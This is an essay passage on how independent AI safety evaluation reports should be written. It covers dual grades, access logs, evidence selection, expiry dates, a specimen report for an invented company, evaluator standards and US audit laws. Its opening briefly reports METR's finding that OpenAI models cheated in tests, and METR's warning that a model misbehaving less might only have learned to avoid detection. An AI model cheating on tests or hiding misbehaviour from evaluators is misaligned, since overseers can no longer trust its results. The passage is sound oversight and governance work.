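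The report should also list cheating separately. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But a better score for the next model might deserve less confidence. METR warned that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might only have learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary test before release couldn't settle the question.

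METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A warning like that is part of the assurance level and belongs next to the verdict.

For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave the range of 75 to 350 minutes first, followed by the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. That order is worth copying, since people tend to remember the first number they read.

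### What a report should print

A report should give two grades, one based only on public evidence and one that also includes the confidential evidence. Readers can check the public grade themselves, and the difference between the two grades shows how much they have to take on trust.

Printing both grades can reveal something the company wanted to keep private. If confidential evidence on two of ten criteria raises the bottom of the range by 12 points, readers can work out that those two criteria average 60. If the evidence covers only one criterion, they learn its exact score. Before seeing the records, the evaluator should therefore get the company's agreement to publish the scores, so that the company can't later call a score confidential because it is bad.

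Next, the report should list the access the evaluator requested and what the company granted or refused. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say evaluators should write a plan before testing, stating the question, the system version and the evidence they need. Evaluators should record any later request with its date, reason and effect on the assessment. Such requests are likely because it is difficult to foresee every form of access an evaluator will need (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Readers can also use the list to check the evaluator and question omissions, such as the lack of a request for incident records.

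A report should state who holds each missing item of evidence, because a gap isn't always the fault of the company under examination. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of an algorithm used by Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. The agency depended on an outside developer for data and failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely information. The same problem could arise with a bank's chatbot if the missing evidence belongs to the company that built the model.

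Readers also need to know who chose the evidence. Suppose a developer has 40 incident records, four of which show a serious failure, and the evaluator reads 12. An evaluator who picks the 12 at random has a 78% chance of seeing at least one of the four, but the chance could be zero if the developer picks them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that giving the developer too much control over the evaluator's notes and records could also undermine the assessment, so the report should mention any such control.

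The company should have a chance to reply. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, it can dispute a finding or fix the problem and have the evaluator test again. Disputes the two sides can't settle stay visible in the record. A published reply helps readers most when it offers new evidence, but even one that only expresses disappointment shows readers that the company offered none.

Each part of the grade needs a date and an expiry date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a test result that expires after 12 months could still be in force after three new releases.

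### A specimen report

Larkfield AI and its Heron 3 model are invented. The company has the same scores as the one in the earlier examples. It averages 70 on six criteria with public evidence and scores 60 on each of two for which it showed the evaluator evidence in confidence. The evaluator has no evidence on the last two criteria. Its best guess for any missing score is 40.

| Entry | Larkfield AI |
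|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices for Heron 3, on ten equally weighted criteria. Excludes Larkfield's other models |
| Grade after confidential evidence | 54 to 74 out of 100; best estimate 62 |
| Grade on public evidence | 42 to 82; best estimate 58 |
| Reason for the difference | Better evidence. Both newly examined practices are more than a year old |
| Assurance | Limited. The score for monitoring relies on a written statement from Larkfield. Without that statement, the range is 48 to 78 |
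| No finding | Protection of model weights and defence against insider threats, because of insufficient evidence |
| Access requested | Heron 3 through an API, 12 of 40 incident records, monitoring logs, security test results, insider-threat records, eight interviews, 20 business days |
| Access granted | Heron 3 through an API, 12 incident records, five interviews, 15 business days |
| Access refused | Monitoring logs, to protect customers' privacy. Security test results and insider-threat records, for security reasons, even on Larkfield's premises. Three interviews and five days, without a reason |
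| Who chose the evidence | The evaluator drew the incident records at random from Larkfield's list. Larkfield chose the five interviewees |
| Redactions | Two passages. One describes an incident and supports the score for incident response. The other affects no score |
| Terms | Larkfield paid a flat fee in advance. It could remove confidential details but couldn't block publication |
| Company reply | Larkfield says that it would score at least 80 on both criteria without a finding. It offered no evidence |
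| Date and expiry | 1 December 2026. Governance scores expire after 12 months, safeguard scores after six, and model tests when Larkfield replaces Heron 3 |

A customer who requires a grade of 50 can accept Larkfield, because the whole range is above 50. A customer who requires 60 can calculate that the two criteria without a finding would have to average at least 30, and can ask Larkfield to prove that they do. If Larkfield's reply is correct, its grade is at least 70, which is within the range. It would be wrong to describe the rise from 58 to 62 as progress, because the practices behind it are old.

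The report also shows how much the limited assurance affects the grade. Readers who don't trust Larkfield's statement about monitoring can use the range of 48 to 78, in which case the customer who requires 50 would have to ask for more evidence. An evaluator could give a similar range for any important statement that comes from the company alone. This would be more useful than a general warning, which most readers skip, that the report relies on information from management.

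The grade of 54 to 74 could still mislead someone whose main worry is theft of the model weights. The specimen is based on the assumption that this gap isn't pervasive. If it were, the evaluator should withhold the overall grade.

### Standards for evaluators and their reports

The best-known standard for independent evaluators is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, the methods and how the findings are presented. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also requires evaluators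 to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the result.

AEF-1 mainly covers the conditions under which an evaluator works, while the specimen records what happened. Larkfield's evaluator had five fewer days than it asked for and didn't choose its interviewees, so it might not meet AEF-1 in full. Readers could judge this for themselves from the access entries, but not from a report that only claimed to follow the standard.

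Adan and colleagues think AEF-1 leaves out an earlier question, whether an evaluator controls the resources it needs to repeat the work. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a 2025 international test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its staff built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show that they ran a model. A report with several names on the cover should therefore state who designed the tests, who ran them and who could run them again.

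Brundage and colleagues also list what an audit report should contain: scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and supporting documentation. The scope should state what was left out and why, such as a refusal of access. The specimen has no recommendations, which is a flaw if the evaluator wants the company to improve. It does have two items that are not on their list, a separate grade for public evidence and a note on who chose the records.

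The two proposals disagree about what a finding should cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an audit of its best-behaved product can miss a riskier internal model. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover one defined AI service or decision process, not the developer or brand in general. Both concerns are valid, and an evaluator can address them in the scope entry. Larkfield's grade covers practices for one model, so nobody should publish it as a grade for the company. To grade the company, an evaluator would have to examine more of its systems.

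They also differ on how to treat a company's refusal to share evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding it. Brundage and colleagues prefer adverse inferences, meaning that the evaluator assumes the withheld evidence is unfavorable. The specimen can fit both approaches because it gives no finding on the two missing criteria but counts each as 0 at the bottom of the range and 40 in the best estimate.

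Public bodies have mostly concentrated on testing models. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States, published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers automated tests, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It is therefore relevant to the scores for Heron 3, but not to a judgement about Larkfield's staff or decisions.

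The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. Their reports should let readers judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. The institute accepts exceptions. The UK AI Security Institute lists these as sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons and methods for breaking safeguards. The specimen could fit both positions by publishing the number and type of questions but not the questions themselves.

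Participants in a discussion summarised by the UK AI Security Institute thought report templates could be useful but left open how flexible they should be, given how much evaluations differ. A sensible compromise is to fix the entries on access, terms and dates, which apply to almost any evaluation, and let evaluators adapt the rest.

Different readers need different reports. Kalkar and colleagues would give the company and an oversight body the full findings, and the public a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its result and its limitations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor confirm that it is fair. Having the evaluator write the summary would be safer, because a company can make a fair-looking summary more flattering by choosing what to put first.

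### What American law requires

Only one American state has so far passed a law requiring AI developers to undergo independent audits. The table covers that law, three related state laws and the voluntary White House accord.

| Measure | Does a developer have to get an audit? | Main rule for audits or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Auditors must be competent and financially independent |
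| California SB 813 | No | Organisations can earn a state designation as independent verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | No | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Developers must disclose how they manage risks |
| White House accord | No legal duty | Companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it the first American law to require annual third-party compliance audits of large frontier developers. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

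According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois bill requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. It also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. The bill exempts some related information from the state's freedom of information law, so readers may have to rely on the published results.

A compliance audit has a narrower scope than a safety grade. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and pass. The verdict "complied, reasonable assurance" would be accurate, but readers would still need a separate judgement of whether the framework was any good. A newspaper that described the company as "independently audited and safe" would be misreporting the verdict.

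California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are about evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an organisation seeking designation under SB 813 must show expertise, independence and documented methods to the state's Government Operations Agency, but no developer has to hire a designated organisation. AB 1405's register will help readers find out who an auditor is, but a registered auditor may still have had poor access to a particular company.

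New York's amended RAISE Act relies on disclosure by developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's earlier transparency law and describes the Illinois law as a step from disclosure to independent verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither the New York law nor the California law requires yearly independent audits.

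A Connecticut pilot programme, enacted in May 2026, will approve up to five organisations to verify AI systems. A company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, so a pass could be worth a lot of money. A court would need to know whether the pass came from months of testing or from a few weeks and a questionnaire. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed organisations to assess the largest developers every six months.

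Legislators could make the access entries in a report compulsory, much as European law requires credit rating agencies to state whether they saw a company's internal documents. The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Until then, an evaluator who wants to publish a list of what a company refused to show has to secure that right in the contract before the company refuses anything.
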